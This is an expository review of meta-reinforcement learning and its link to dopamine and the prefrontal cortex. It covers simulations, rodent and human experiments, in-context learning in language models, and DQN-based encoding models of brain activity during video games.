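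In *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals*, Guan, Verch and colleagues (2024) built a deep network that learns without backpropagation between layers. In their algorithm, Artificial Dopamine, each layer estimates the value of every action and learns from its own temporal-difference error. The network averages the layers' estimates to choose an action. Higher layers can influence lower ones only by passing their activity down at the next time step.

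The team tested it on 14 tasks, including five simplified Atari games and five simulated-robot tasks. It did slightly better than a DQN of similar size on two of the games, about as well on one and worse on two. On the robot tasks it came close to two leading algorithms that use backpropagation, but needed somewhat more experience. A version in which each layer learned ten quantiles performed similarly on these tasks, so local errors can also support distributional learning.

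The layers still depended on each other. A single layer failed on the two hardest games, Seaquest and Asterix, and making it wider did not help. Removing the connections from higher to lower layers also caused large drops in performance on both games. So the network still passed information between layers, but as activity instead of errors.

This removes one objection to comparing dopamine with deep reinforcement learning, at least for tasks of this size. The algorithm is not a model of the nucleus accumbens, whose cells do not form clear layers. It also needs a separate set of connections for each possible action, which kept the team from trying the hardest robot tasks.

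## How can reinforcement learning train a network to learn by itself?

The agents described so far learn by changing the connections between their units, which takes a great deal of experience. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) note that a DQN needs nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master an Atari game, compared with two hours for the human player in the same study. They attribute most of the gap to the human's prior knowledge, which the network has to build from nothing. Meta-reinforcement learning supplies such knowledge by training a network on many related tasks. This training is slow, but afterwards the network can learn a new task of the same kind in a few tries, without changing its connections further.

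Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, developed the same idea in parallel. Both groups built on older work. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces learning with fixed weights back to the early 1990s, and describes a network from 2001 that learned new mathematical functions this way. At each step, the network received the correct answer to the previous step. A reinforcement learner isn't given correct answers, so the 2016 networks received their last action and the reward it brought.

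### A slow rule that trains a fast learner

The method needs a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into one another so that its activity at each moment depends partly on its activity the moment before. Wang and colleagues used a type of unit called an LSTM, which updates a stored number at every step:

new memory = keep × old memory + admit × new input

The network sets the "keep" and "admit" gates to values between 0 and 1, based on its current input and activity. When "keep" is close to 1, the unit can hold information for many steps.

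The network outputs a probability for each action and a value estimate. An ordinary reinforcement learning rule computes a temporal-difference error over several steps. If the outcome was better than the value estimate predicted, the rule changes the weights (the strengths of the connections) to make the chosen actions more likely. It also traces the error back through earlier steps, so connections that stored a useful memory earlier get credit too.

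Learning to learn comes from the choice of tasks and isn't built into this rule. Suppose one lever gives a reward on 75% of pulls and another on 25%, and a coin toss decides which is which at the start of each episode. A network that always pulls the left lever wins 50% of the time on average. Repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss wins about 62.5%, and keeping a running tally of each lever's results wins nearly 75% in a long episode. Since always favoring one lever doesn't raise the average reward, the slow rule has to strengthen connections that make each choice depend on what has just happened. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, their networks performed at chance.

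### One episode, step by step

A trained network starts a new episode with these levers, its weights frozen. Each outcome is evidence about both levers, because exactly one of them is good. For an ideal learner, a win on the right or a loss on the left triples the odds that the right lever is better, and a loss on the right or a win on the left divides those odds by three.

| Pull | Choice | Outcome | Chance that the right lever is better |
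|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.50 |
| 1 | Left | No reward | 0.75 |
| 2 | Right | Reward | 0.90 |
| 3 | Right | Reward | 0.96 |
| 4 | Right | No reward | 0.90 |
| 5 | Right | Reward | 0.96 |

The network doesn't have to compute these probabilities exactly, but its activity must represent something similar. After the first pull, the inputs "left" and "no reward" shift the activity towards a pattern that favours the right lever. By the fourth pull, it favours that lever strongly enough that one loss doesn't make the network switch.

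The weights store what is true in every episode: that the levers are opposites, how much an outcome should count, and that exploration should stop after a while. The activity stores what is true only in the current episode, such as which lever looks better. When the episode ends, the experimenters reset the activity, which erases the information about which lever was better. The weights remain, so the network can still learn which lever is better in the next episode.

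### What the networks learned

In the first test by Wang and colleagues, the two levers had unrelated chances of reward. A network with 48 LSTM units trained on 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, then played 300 new episodes with its weights frozen. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for this problem, but more than the Gittins index method, which is optimal here. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical run would do worse.

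The learned algorithm also depends on the training tasks. Networks trained on linked levers, like those in the example, did better on linked levers than networks trained on unrelated levers, but did worse on unrelated levers because they had learned to rely on a link that wasn't there.

To do well at another task, the network had to give up immediate reward for information. Of eleven levers, nine paid 1, one paid 5, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1, an amount that revealed which lever paid 5. An episode lasted five pulls. Searching at random among the other ten levers would earn about 11 per episode. Pulling the informative lever first and then the best lever four times earns about 20.6, and the slow rule trained the network to do this.

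Duan and colleagues found that the method struggles on problems with more levers and pulls. With 10 levers and 100 pulls, their network earned 83.5 on average, against 82.8 for an approximate Gittins method. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9 against 463.7. A network of the same design matched the Gittins method when they trained it to copy that method's choices. The network's activity could therefore support a better algorithm than reinforcement had found, so the limitation lay in the slow rule. In small mazes seen through a simulated camera, successful runs averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, although the network sometimes searched again for a target it had already found.

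### Dopamine as the trainer of the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists had found that prefrontal neurons track recent choices and rewards and combine them into estimates of what each option is worth. The prefrontal cortex seemed to contain a complete reinforcement learner that works through neural activity. Dopamine was thought to drive another learner by changing synapses, the connections between neurons. In 2018, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and six colleagues at DeepMind proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that dopamine trains the prefrontal learner.

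| In the model | In the brain |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Prefrontal cortex, with the parts of the striatum and thalamus that form loops with it |
| Error that trains the weights | Dopamine |
| Weights | Synapses throughout this circuit |
| Changing activity | Fast learning within a task |
| Series of related tasks | An animal's varied but regular experience |

The theory still treats dopamine as a reward prediction error, but it proposes that dopamine changes synapses more slowly. In the standard account, dopamine changes synapses quickly enough to affect an animal's choices seconds later. Wang and Kurth-Nelson knew of no direct evidence for such rapid change. Their theory doesn't require it, because prefrontal activity guides the next choice while dopamine shapes the circuit over many tasks.

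They tested the idea in six simulations of published experiments. Each simulation used much the same architecture, trained from scratch on its task and then tested with frozen weights. They looked for the broad patterns seen in the animals and did not tune the model to fit the data closely. The model treats most of the prefrontal cortex as one uniform network, and its slow learning rule relies on backpropagation, which dopamine alone can't carry out.

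### Fast learning in the simulated cortex

In the first simulation, the network chose between two targets whose chances of reward rose the longer they went unchosen. A target that starts at 0.1, for example, reaches about 0.41 after four trials unchosen. A good strategy is to sample each target in proportion to what it yields. The network did this, as monkeys had in earlier experiments, even when tested on reward chances it had not seen in training. Its units also encoded the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two and the current value of the choice, as did cells in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex.

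The second simulation tested how learning speed should adapt to changing conditions. In an experiment by Behrens and others, people chose between two options whose chances of reward were steady in some periods and volatile in others. People learned faster in volatile periods, when old outcomes soon stop being informative. The team trained its network on 40,000 episodes with changing volatility, using a learning rate of 0.00005. They then froze the weights, fitted a simple error-correcting model to the network's choices, and found effective learning rates orders of magnitude higher than the training rate. These effective rates rose in volatile periods, as people's did.

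The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, since one scales changes to weights and the other changes to a prediction of reward. The frozen weights are better evidence that the fast learning happened in the network's activity. About 37% of the network's units tracked volatility, and learning slowed when the two that tracked it most strongly were suppressed, so the network was using that information.

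*Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* found a related effect in people, whose striatal responses to prediction errors came to depend on the learning rate that suited the current environment. The study could not show whether the fast learning came from changes in neural activity or in synapses.

The fifth simulation used Harry Harlow's experiment from the 1940s, which gave rise to the phrase "learning to learn". A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. Their positions were shuffled over six trials, and then two new objects replaced them. At first the monkeys took several trials to settle on the right object in each pair. After a few hundred pairs, they guessed on the first trial and were right from the second trial on.

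The simulated version showed pairs of photographs on a screen of 84 by 84 pixels, and the network had to turn its view towards the one it chose. Of 50 networks with different random starting weights, 14 reached top performance. These 14 performed at chance on the first trial and almost perfectly from the second, even with photographs that were new to them. Their learning curves resembled the monkeys', but the comparison leaves out the other 36 networks. The successful networks took a median of 4,875 episodes to get from just above chance to their best, far more than the monkeys needed.

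### Dopamine errors that reflect the structure of a task

Some dopamine recordings are hard to explain if the cells learn only from direct experience. In one experiment, monkeys looked at a target on the left or right, and only one side brought juice. The sides sometimes swapped without warning. Suppose the juice switches from left to right. An ordinary learner that keeps a separate estimate for each side would lower its estimate for the left when no juice came, but leave its estimate for the right at 0 until it tried that side. The monkeys' dopamine cells responded more strongly to the right target the next time it appeared, before it had brought any juice since the switch.

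The network in the third simulation produced the same kind of error. It had learned that the sides swap, so one missing reward changed both of its value estimates, which are used to calculate the prediction errors. However, the dopamine response to an inferred change was smaller in the monkeys than in the model.

The fourth simulation used the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish habits from planning. Action A leads to room 1 on 80% of trials and to room 2 on the rest, and action B does the opposite. One room gives a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. Suppose an agent picks B, ends up in room 1 by chance and gets a reward. A *model-free* learner, which repeats whatever came before a reward, picks B again. A *model-based* learner, which uses its knowledge of where actions lead, picks A because A is more likely to lead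 back to room 1.

The network behaved like a model-based learner, although a model-free rule had trained it. Its prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89). When the team removed the part of the model-free errors that overlapped with the model-based ones, the remainder was uncorrelated with the network's errors (r² = 5.8 × 10⁻⁷). These figures come from one of eight trained networks. The network was more purely model-based than the people in the best-known version of the experiment, who showed a mixture of the two kinds of learning.

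This result doesn't prove that the network was planning. It could have learned one habit for when room 1 is giving rewards and another for when room 2 is, and used recent rewards only to tell which applied. Wang and colleagues suspected this in 2016, and the 2018 analyses could not rule it out. The team therefore built a harder task with 32 situations, in which the rewards moved in every episode. The network received the reward locations as input, had five steps to process them and then made five moves. It scored close to the maximum and beat an agent that took the shortest path to the largest reward. This is better evidence that the slow rule can produce something like planning. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to a network that learns which computations are worth the resources they use.

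### A second role for dopamine, and the predictions

The fast learner needs information about the reward it has just received. In most of the simulations, the designers supplied this as a separate input. In the brain, the taste of juice might carry the information, but dopamine itself might too.

The sixth simulation explored this possibility by modeling an experiment in which rats chose between a small certain reward and a large risky one. Suppressing dopamine when a lever gave a reward made the rats choose that lever less, and triggering dopamine when the risky lever gave no reward made them choose it more. The usual explanation is that dopamine changed their synapses. Wang and Kurth-Nelson gave the part of their model that chooses actions the prediction error instead of the reward, then raised or lowered that input. The model's choices shifted as the rats' had, even though its weights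 were frozen. A change in choices after dopamine stimulation therefore isn't enough to show that synapses have changed.

In a summary of the work for general readers, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) go further, writing that the frozen-weight results show that dopamine-like reward also conveys information about a task's structure. But the simulations show only that a network can use reward in this way when its designers feed it in. Whether dopamine plays this role in the prefrontal cortex is a question for experiments on animals, as are the predictions that the team offered:

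- Disrupting brief dopamine signals while an animal first learns a task like the two-step task or Harlow's should prevent model-based behaviour from developing.
- Damaging or silencing the prefrontal cortex, or the parts of the striatum linked to it, should remove the influence of task structure from dopamine errors.
- Brief dopamine signals should change synapses in the prefrontal circuit only slowly, with no effect within seconds.
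- Activity in the trained network should help predict neural activity in animals doing the same tasks.

The first prediction is the most distinctive because it concerns when dopamine matters. The same disruption should harm this behaviour much less once the animal has learned how such tasks work, provided that dopamine doesn't also signal reward to the prefrontal cortex.

### Learning from context

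Language models can also learn without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt pairs "strawberry" with "red" and "banana" with "yellow", a model can usually supply the colour for "plum". *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the reinforcement learning version to the two 2016 papers. Most current models are transformers, which use the text or experience in their context directly instead of carrying a running memory forward as an LSTM does.

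A transformer can even run temporal-difference learning in its activity. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes weights that make each layer perform one round of this update on the experience in the context:

w ← w + sum over steps of δ × φ(now)

Here δ is the temporal-difference error at each step, and φ is a list of numbers that describes a situation. The value estimate is the sum of those numbers weighted by w. The transformer's own weights stay fixed, and w is only a temporary result. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a single simplified layer can do the same by writing out intermediate results and processing them repeatedly. These constructions prove that a network can learn this way, but not that large trained models do.

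A network that adapts quickly may only be recognising a familiar task. With the 75% and 25% levers, only two episodes are possible, so the network just has to work out which one it is in. Moeini and colleagues report that the early agents did well only on tasks similar to those in training, perhaps because they acted as if they were in the closest familiar task. Later agents cope better with unfamiliar tasks, but researchers have not explained why.

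Researchers have recently applied the 2016 method to language models. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give a small language model three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the model writes a reflection, which stays in its context for the next attempt. Training credits each attempt with its own reward plus 0.6 of the next attempt's reward and 0.36 of the one after, so a failed first attempt still earns credit if it leads to success on the second. Success rates were higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, use a similar method for tasks with several agents, but base the training objective on the reward in the final attempt.

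A language model without such training may not learn from reward in the same sense. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) studies models with frozen weights that read records of past attempts and their rewards, and concludes that this is closer to ordinary in-context learning than to reinforcement learning. This fits the 2016 results, in which the ability to learn from reward came from training on tasks that required it.

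What a model learns from context is also temporary. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) proposes training the gains from experience into a model's weights, so that they last after the experience has left its context. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, argue that people face a similar trade-off between learning quickly and retaining what they learn. They let a network learn through both its activity and its weights. When it worked out a task from context, it made few errors, so its weights changed little and it later remembered less. When they made the context harder to use, the network learned more slowly but remembered more. In experiments, people also learn more slowly but retain more when their working memory is under a heavier load.

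Russin and colleagues link learning from context to working memory in the prefrontal cortex, but other brain regions may support it too. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes a transformer trained on navigation tasks modelled on rodent experiments. It learned new environments from context by storing intermediate results in memory and retrieving them when it had to choose. This strategy was neither model-free nor model-based in the standard sense. The transformer's representations resembled those of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which support memory and navigation. Fast learning with frozen weights therefore doesn't point specifically to the prefrontal cortex.

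## Does the prefrontal cortex work as a meta-reinforcement learner?

The 2018 case for the prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learner rested on simulations of experiments that other laboratories had already published. These simulations show that a network trained by reward can come to behave like a monkey, but the monkey may learn by a different mechanism. Experimenters can directly test one of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's claims, that slow changes to synapses produce a fast learning system, which then works through neural activity alone.

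To mimic frozen network weights in an animal, experimenters have to stop synapses from changing without disturbing the cells' firing. If the prefrontal cortex works as a meta-reinforcement learner, blocking this plasticity should slow an animal that is still learning how a task works but make no difference once it is an expert. Silencing the same cells in an expert should have a large effect. If the region instead learned from each reward by changing its synapses, blocking plasticity would impair experts too.

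### Plasticity and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, ran these tests in mice. A thirsty mouse licked either a left or a right spout. On each trial, the equipment loaded water into one spout with probability 0.6 and into the other with probability 0.1 (or 0.525 and 0.175). These probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over weeks of training, the mice learned to choose the side that had recently given more water.

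The team also trained five recurrent networks on the task. The networks' weights changed only at the end of each 500-trial session, so within a session they could learn only through their activity. The networks used simple units without LSTM gates, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on such gates.

Mice and networks had both learned to learn from reward, but the networks also tended to switch sides regardless of reward. This exploited a feature of the task that the mice had not learned to use. A loaded spout kept its water until the mouse licked it, so an unvisited spout became more likely to hold water over time. After eight trials unvisited, a spout with a 0.1 chance of being loaded on each trial has a 0.61 chance of holding water.

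To block plasticity, the team gave orbitofrontal cells a light-activated protein that inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen. The light prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections intact, and it did not alter the cells' firing. Five mice received the light for three seconds after every choice in all 30 training sessions. They kept pace with five control mice for the first five days, then fell behind, although they still learned. They relied less on recent rewards and took longer to settle on a consistent strategy.

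Five other mice learned the task normally before the team blocked plasticity on alternate days. Blocking it then had no detectable effect on their performance or their use of recent rewards. But when the team silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in six trained mice between choices, past rewards lost most of their influence. Each mouse instead fell back on a preference for one side, which drifted over days. Silencing 30% of a trained network's units had a similar effect.

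These results fit the theory well and are hard to reconcile with the idea that the orbitofrontal cortex stores each new value in its own synapses. They are weaker evidence against the standard account of dopamine, because that account places the rapid synaptic changes in the striatum, where the experiment didn't block plasticity. Hattori and colleagues note that the protein doesn't block every form of plasticity, and a small effect could go unnoticed in five mice.

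Another result suggests that the fast learner extends beyond the orbitofrontal cortex. After a trial in which this region was silenced, the mice largely went back to using past rewards. If only orbitofrontal activity had held the record of those rewards, silencing it should have erased the record. Hattori and colleagues think that other regions help to maintain and update values.

The team also followed the same orbitofrontal cells through training in seven mice. As training went on, the cells' activity carried more information about the value of the side just chosen and about the total value of both sides. The patterns that carried this information became more stable as the mice's strategies did. The signal for the difference in value between left and right, which should decide the choice, also grew stronger in the networks, but not in the mice. The experiment did not manipulate dopamine,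 so it doesn't show whether dopamine trained the orbitofrontal cortex, as the theory claims.

### Rats learn that rewards run out

Mice that follow recent rewards are using a fairly simple rule. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) studied rats that had to learn when not to follow recent rewards. Four rats ran through a maze with three patches, each containing two ports that sometimes gave sweetened milk. For the first week or two, each port's chance of reward stayed the same for 60 trials at a time. Then the team added a rule. If a rat kept alternating between the two ports in a patch, their chances of reward fell, and they recovered only when the rat went to another patch.

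At first, the rats usually stayed in a patch until it stopped giving rewards. After several days, they often left the best patch early, visited a poorer one briefly and returned, even if the poorer patch had just rewarded them. A learner that only repeats what has recently worked would not do this.

The team recorded 70 to 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner face of each hemisphere, and decoded a "switch value" from their activity. This value is high when leaving the patch looks better than staying. On the first day with the new rule, a reward lowered the switch value. By days five to seven, the switch value rose after a rat entered a new patch, even if the rat had just received a reward there. It also dropped sharply as rats entered a patch that had had time to recover, before they knew whether they would get a reward. This anticipatory drop grew with training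 in three of the four rats. Individual cells encoded value about as strongly as before, so the change was in how the population's activity evolved over time.

This agrees with the theory's claim that experience changes how prefrontal activity responds to reward. But Sun and colleagues did not examine synapses or report silencing the region. The new activity might reflect learning elsewhere that reached the prefrontal cortex through its inputs. Any theory in which this region represents what a rat expects would also predict some change once the rat had learned the rule.

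### Changing dopamine in trained animals

If fast learning happens through prefrontal activity, a trained animal shouldn't need a dopamine prediction error to learn from its latest reward. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, tested this with a mouse version of the two-step task. Mice chose left or right to reach an upper or lower water port, and when one port became more rewarding, the other became less so.

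The dopamine signals reflected this structure. After a reward at the upper port, the response to the lower port on the next trial was smaller, although the mouse had learned nothing new about the lower port directly. The team then activated dopamine cells in seven mice just as a sound signalled whether water was coming. This did not change the mice's next choice. The data favoured no effect over a reward-like effect by about 20 to 1. Inhibiting the cells at that moment in seven other mice made no difference either.

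This supports the view that rewards can guide the next choice through neural activity. It also counts against the suggestion, from the sixth 2018 simulation, that dopamine itself carries information about reward to the prefrontal cortex. If it did, the extra dopamine should have affected the mice's choices.

Dopamine did have a fast effect when the team activated the cells just after a left or right choice, making the mice slightly more likely to repeat that choice on the next trial. To explain why the timing mattered, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues propose that dopamine strengthens the latest action in the situation where the animal took it. Just after a left choice, that action is going left, but at the outcome it is poking the lit water port, which doesn't affect the next left or right choice. This explanation fits the standard account of rapid learning in the striatum better than a theory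 in which dopamine works only slowly.

The mice already knew the task, so the experiment does not test whether disrupting dopamine during initial training prevents model-based behaviour. In people, Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, found that raising dopamine levels made choices in a two-step task more model-based. According to the review *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, people with Parkinson's disease were less model-based than healthy people when off their dopamine medication, and the medication corrected this. Both studies changed the general level of dopamine around the time of the test, so they also don't show whether brief dopamine prediction errors had built the ability to make model-based choices.

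Another of the 2018 predictions was that silencing the prefrontal cortex should remove the influence of task structure on dopamine prediction errors. Testing this requires silencing the cortex and recording dopamine in the same animals. Hattori and colleagues silenced the cortex and Blanco-Pozo and colleagues recorded dopamine, but in separate studies.

### A map of task states

The orbitofrontal cortex might supply information to a learner elsewhere in the brain instead of doing the learning. Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024), in *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, argue that the region helps represent the *task state*, which is everything an animal needs to know to predict the outcome of a choice, including things it can't see. In one of their experiments, people chose between moving, coloured stimuli after a cue indicated whether colour or motion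 would determine the reward. Brain activity that reflected value also reflected which feature mattered. Deep reinforcement learning networks mix states and values in a similar way, so recordings alone may not show whether a region learns or only represents the task state.

Silencing the prefrontal cortex could show whether it does the fast learning or only provides a map of the task. If it only provides a map, an animal without it should still learn from rewards but lose track of the task's hidden structure. If it does the fast learning, recent rewards should stop affecting the animal's choices.

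In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues (2020) gave mice two water ports, only one of which was active at a time. In one version, each poke at the active port had a 0.9 chance of bringing water and a 0.3 chance of shutting the port down. A reward proves that the port was active, so it has a 0.7 chance of still being active. One failed poke then lowers that chance to about 0.13, whether the mouse has just had one reward or ten. An ideal mouse would therefore ignore the number of earlier rewards when deciding how many failures to tolerate.

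Trained mice did ignore the number of earlier rewards, although beginners had stayed longer after more rewards. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex brought this habit back. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex made mice stay longer overall, but the number of earlier rewards still had no effect.

The result favours a map, because mice without a working orbitofrontal cortex still responded to rewards, but more crudely. In Hattori and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, past rewards lost most of their influence on the mice's choices, as the meta-learning theory predicts. The difference may come from the tasks, since mice at a single port poked several times in quick succession, while Hattori's mice had to retain information for at least two seconds between choices.

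### Learning by prediction

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues propose that the cortex learns hidden states by predicting what will happen next. In their model, a recurrent network representing the prefrontal cortex learns to predict the next observation, such as which port will light up or whether water will come. A second network, representing the basal ganglia (a group of regions that includes the striatum), uses reward prediction errors to learn which actions to take. The model still adapts from trial to trial through its prefrontal activity when all weights are frozen. It also reproduces the effects of stimulating dopamine at the two moments.

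In this model, as in meta-reinforcement learning, slow synaptic changes produce fast learning in activity. The two models differ over whether reward or prediction drives the slow changes. Disrupting dopamine during training would make it hard for an animal to learn good choices under either model, so experimenters would have to record the cortex as well as behaviour to tell them apart. Cortical activity should still track the hidden state if prediction trains the cortex, even while the animal chooses badly, but not if reward does. Even this test could mislead if dopamine also carries errors about neutral events, as Costa and colleagues' experiments on rats suggest.

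Similar activity in a network and a brain does not show how the brain learned. Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, found that prefrontal activity in two monkeys tracked the probability that the better option had switched. Activity in their recurrent networks tracked it too, but those networks were trained to copy the choices of a Bayesian model, not trained by reward. Chen and colleagues found a similar match with a network that was trained by reward. As the network chose between two options, its activity alternated between representing their values, as orbitofrontal activity does in macaques, and it alternated more before mistakes. This supports the 2018 prediction that activity in such networks would resemble neural activity, but it doesn't show that reward trained the macaques' cortex.

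Reward and prediction may also work together. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) adds a module trained by prediction to a meta-reinforcement learner, aiming to bring the learner's internal activity closer to an ideal observer's beliefs.

### Two systems and an arbitrator

In an older account, the brain has separate model-free and model-based systems. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* (Lee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence that the brain arbitrates between them based on how uncertain each system's estimates are. The 2018 model needs no arbitrator because a single network produces the model-based behaviour.

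If model-based and model-free control are separate systems, damage should be able to impair one and spare the other. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the upper outer part of the right prefrontal cortex, which made people's choices less model-based. Disrupting the left side had this effect only in people with low working memory capacity. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Smittenaar, Prichard and colleagues, 2014) then tried to boost model-based choice by passing a weak current through the right side in 22 adults. The current changed neither model-based nor model-free control, though the study may have had only about a 60% chance of detecting a real effect.

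The 2013 result does not rule out meta-reinforcement learning, because disrupting a fast prefrontal learner could leave slower habits to control behavior. Anatomical evidence supports the idea of two systems more specifically. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a study in which the strength of one pathway between the cortex and the striatum predicted how often people slipped into habitual actions, while the strength of another predicted how flexibly they pursued goals. A single network could develop such a division, but the 2018 model gives no reason to expect it.

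### Where the model departs from anatomy

The prefrontal cortex, striatum and thalamus form several parallel loops, but the 2018 model merges them into one network and has dopamine train all of it. On a common view, dopamine mainly trains the striatum, which controls what information enters the prefrontal cortex. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model is closer to this view because it separates a recurrent cortex from a striatum that learns from reward.

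The loops also make Hattori and colleagues' experiment harder to interpret. It provides the best causal evidence for the theory, but it tested the orbitofrontal cortex. Most of the findings that Wang and Kurth-Nelson simulated came from a different loop, which runs through the upper prefrontal cortex.

This evidence also comes from mice, and results from monkeys are less clear. Vertechi and colleagues cite a study in which removing the orbitofrontal cortex by suction, which also cuts nerve fibres passing through it, impaired monkeys' ability to adjust when rewards switched, but killing the region's cells with a toxin did not.

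## What do game-playing networks predict about human brain activity?

Most of the experiments described so far used tasks with a few odours, ports or levers, and the experimenters decided in advance which features mattered. Someone playing a video game has to learn which features matter from the pixels on the screen, and so does a deep Q-network (DQN), which turns screen images into a value estimate for each action. Several research groups have therefore scanned people playing video games and tested how well activity inside such networks predicts the players' brain activity.

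### How an encoding model works

The researchers use functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains many thousands of neurons, and its blood oxygen rises several seconds after they become more active. An encoding model is a regression that predicts this signal from a set of features, in this case the activity of a network's hidden layers. Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, built encoding models for three Atari games in these steps:

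1. Train a DQN on the game, using only its own play.
2. Record the frames that a person sees while playing in the scanner, and feed them to the trained network. The network does not play at this stage.
3. Reduce the activity of each of the four hidden layers to 100 features, each a weighted combination of many units.
4. Average the resulting 400 features over each second. Make two copies, delayed by five and six seconds to allow for the slow rise in blood oxygen, which gives 800 features.
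5. For each voxel, find the weights that best predict its signal from these features.
6. Use the weights to predict the signal in a scanning run that played no part in the fitting, and correlate the prediction with the real signal.

The reduction and the final test matter because a DQN of this design has about 21,600 hidden units, while each person played each game for only about 5,300 seconds. With more features than measurements, a regression can fit the data perfectly even if the features are meaningless. For the same reason, step 5 penalises large weights. It minimises

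sum of (measured signal − predicted signal)² + λ × sum of weights²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method is called ridge regression.

A correlation of 0.5 in the final step would mean that the features account for about a quarter of the variation in a voxel's signal. The regression can combine the features freely and does so differently for each voxel, so this correlation would not show that any single unit behaves like a neuron.

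### Where the match lies

Over four days, six people each played Pong, the racing game Enduro and Space Invaders for an hour and a half per game. When a person moved left, the DQN also tended to estimate a higher value for moving left. A simple classifier using the activity of the DQN's hidden layers correctly identified whether the person was moving left or right 84% of the time in Enduro, 75% in Pong and 68% in Space Invaders, compared with 50% for guessing.

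The encoding models predicted brain activity best along the dorsal visual pathway, which runs from the visual cortex at the back of the head up to the posterior parietal cortex and helps guide movements by sight. The models also predicted activity in motor and premotor cortex. They were less accurate in the ventral pathway, which runs down towards the temples and helps recognise objects. Cross and colleagues found this difference in every participant and every game.

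In Enduro and Pong, the network's third layer had large weights in every brain region, and even early visual cortex most resembled the third and fourth layers. The team did not find the clear progression one might expect, with early layers matching early visual areas and later layers matching regions further along. This is probably because the first layer barely transforms the image. In Pong, the pattern of similarities between moments was almost the same in the first layer as in the raw pixels (r = 0.9). In a person, the retina and other structures have already compressed the image before it reaches the cortex.

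Any good description of the screen might predict activity in visual areas, so the team compared the DQN with four alternatives:

| Features used to predict brain activity | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The player's button presses | Whether movement alone explains the match |
| A linear summary of the pixels | Whether simple visual properties explain it |
| An autoencoder, a network trained only to compress and rebuild the images | Whether learning about images is enough without reward |
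| A DQN trained on one of the other games | Whether the network has to know this game |

The DQN trained on the right game predicted brain activity better than all four alternatives in five of the six participants. The autoencoder and the DQN from the wrong game also did better than the linear summary, so part of the match comes from using a nonlinear network. In a regression that combined the DQN, the autoencoder and the pixel summary, each explained some activity that the others did not.

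The comparison with the autoencoder suggests that learning from reward makes a network's features more brain-like, but the two networks were also trained on different data. The DQN learned from 25 million steps of its own play, whereas the autoencoder learned from eight of one participant's runs. More varied experience could explain some of the DQN's advantage.

### What the shared features keep and ignore

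The positions of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball describe everything that matters in Pong. Cross and colleagues labelled these in every frame and built a dissimilarity matrix, a table of how much these values differed between each pair of moments. They built similar tables from the pixels and from each layer of the DQN. The table for the labels had a correlation of only 0.06 with the one for the pixels, but 0.55 with the one for the fourth layer. Training had organised the network's representation of the image around the ball and paddles. Tables built from activity in the players' visual, parietal and motor areas also correlated with the table for the labels in all six people.

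The third layer of the DQN has 64 filters, each of which detects one kind of pattern anywhere on the screen. Filters that carried more information about the ball and paddles predicted brain activity better. In Enduro, a filter that responded to cars and the sides of the road was one of the best predictors in every participant.

Features useful for choosing actions should also ignore visual changes that are irrelevant to the choice. The colours in Enduro change greatly with the time of day and the weather, but the players' steering did not depend on them. For each brain region, the team tested whether the filters that best predicted its activity were also least affected by the weather. This tendency was stronger in the posterior parietal cortex than in early visual cortex. The result was similar in Space Invaders for the number of invaders on the screen, which greatly changes the image but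 has little to do with which way to move.

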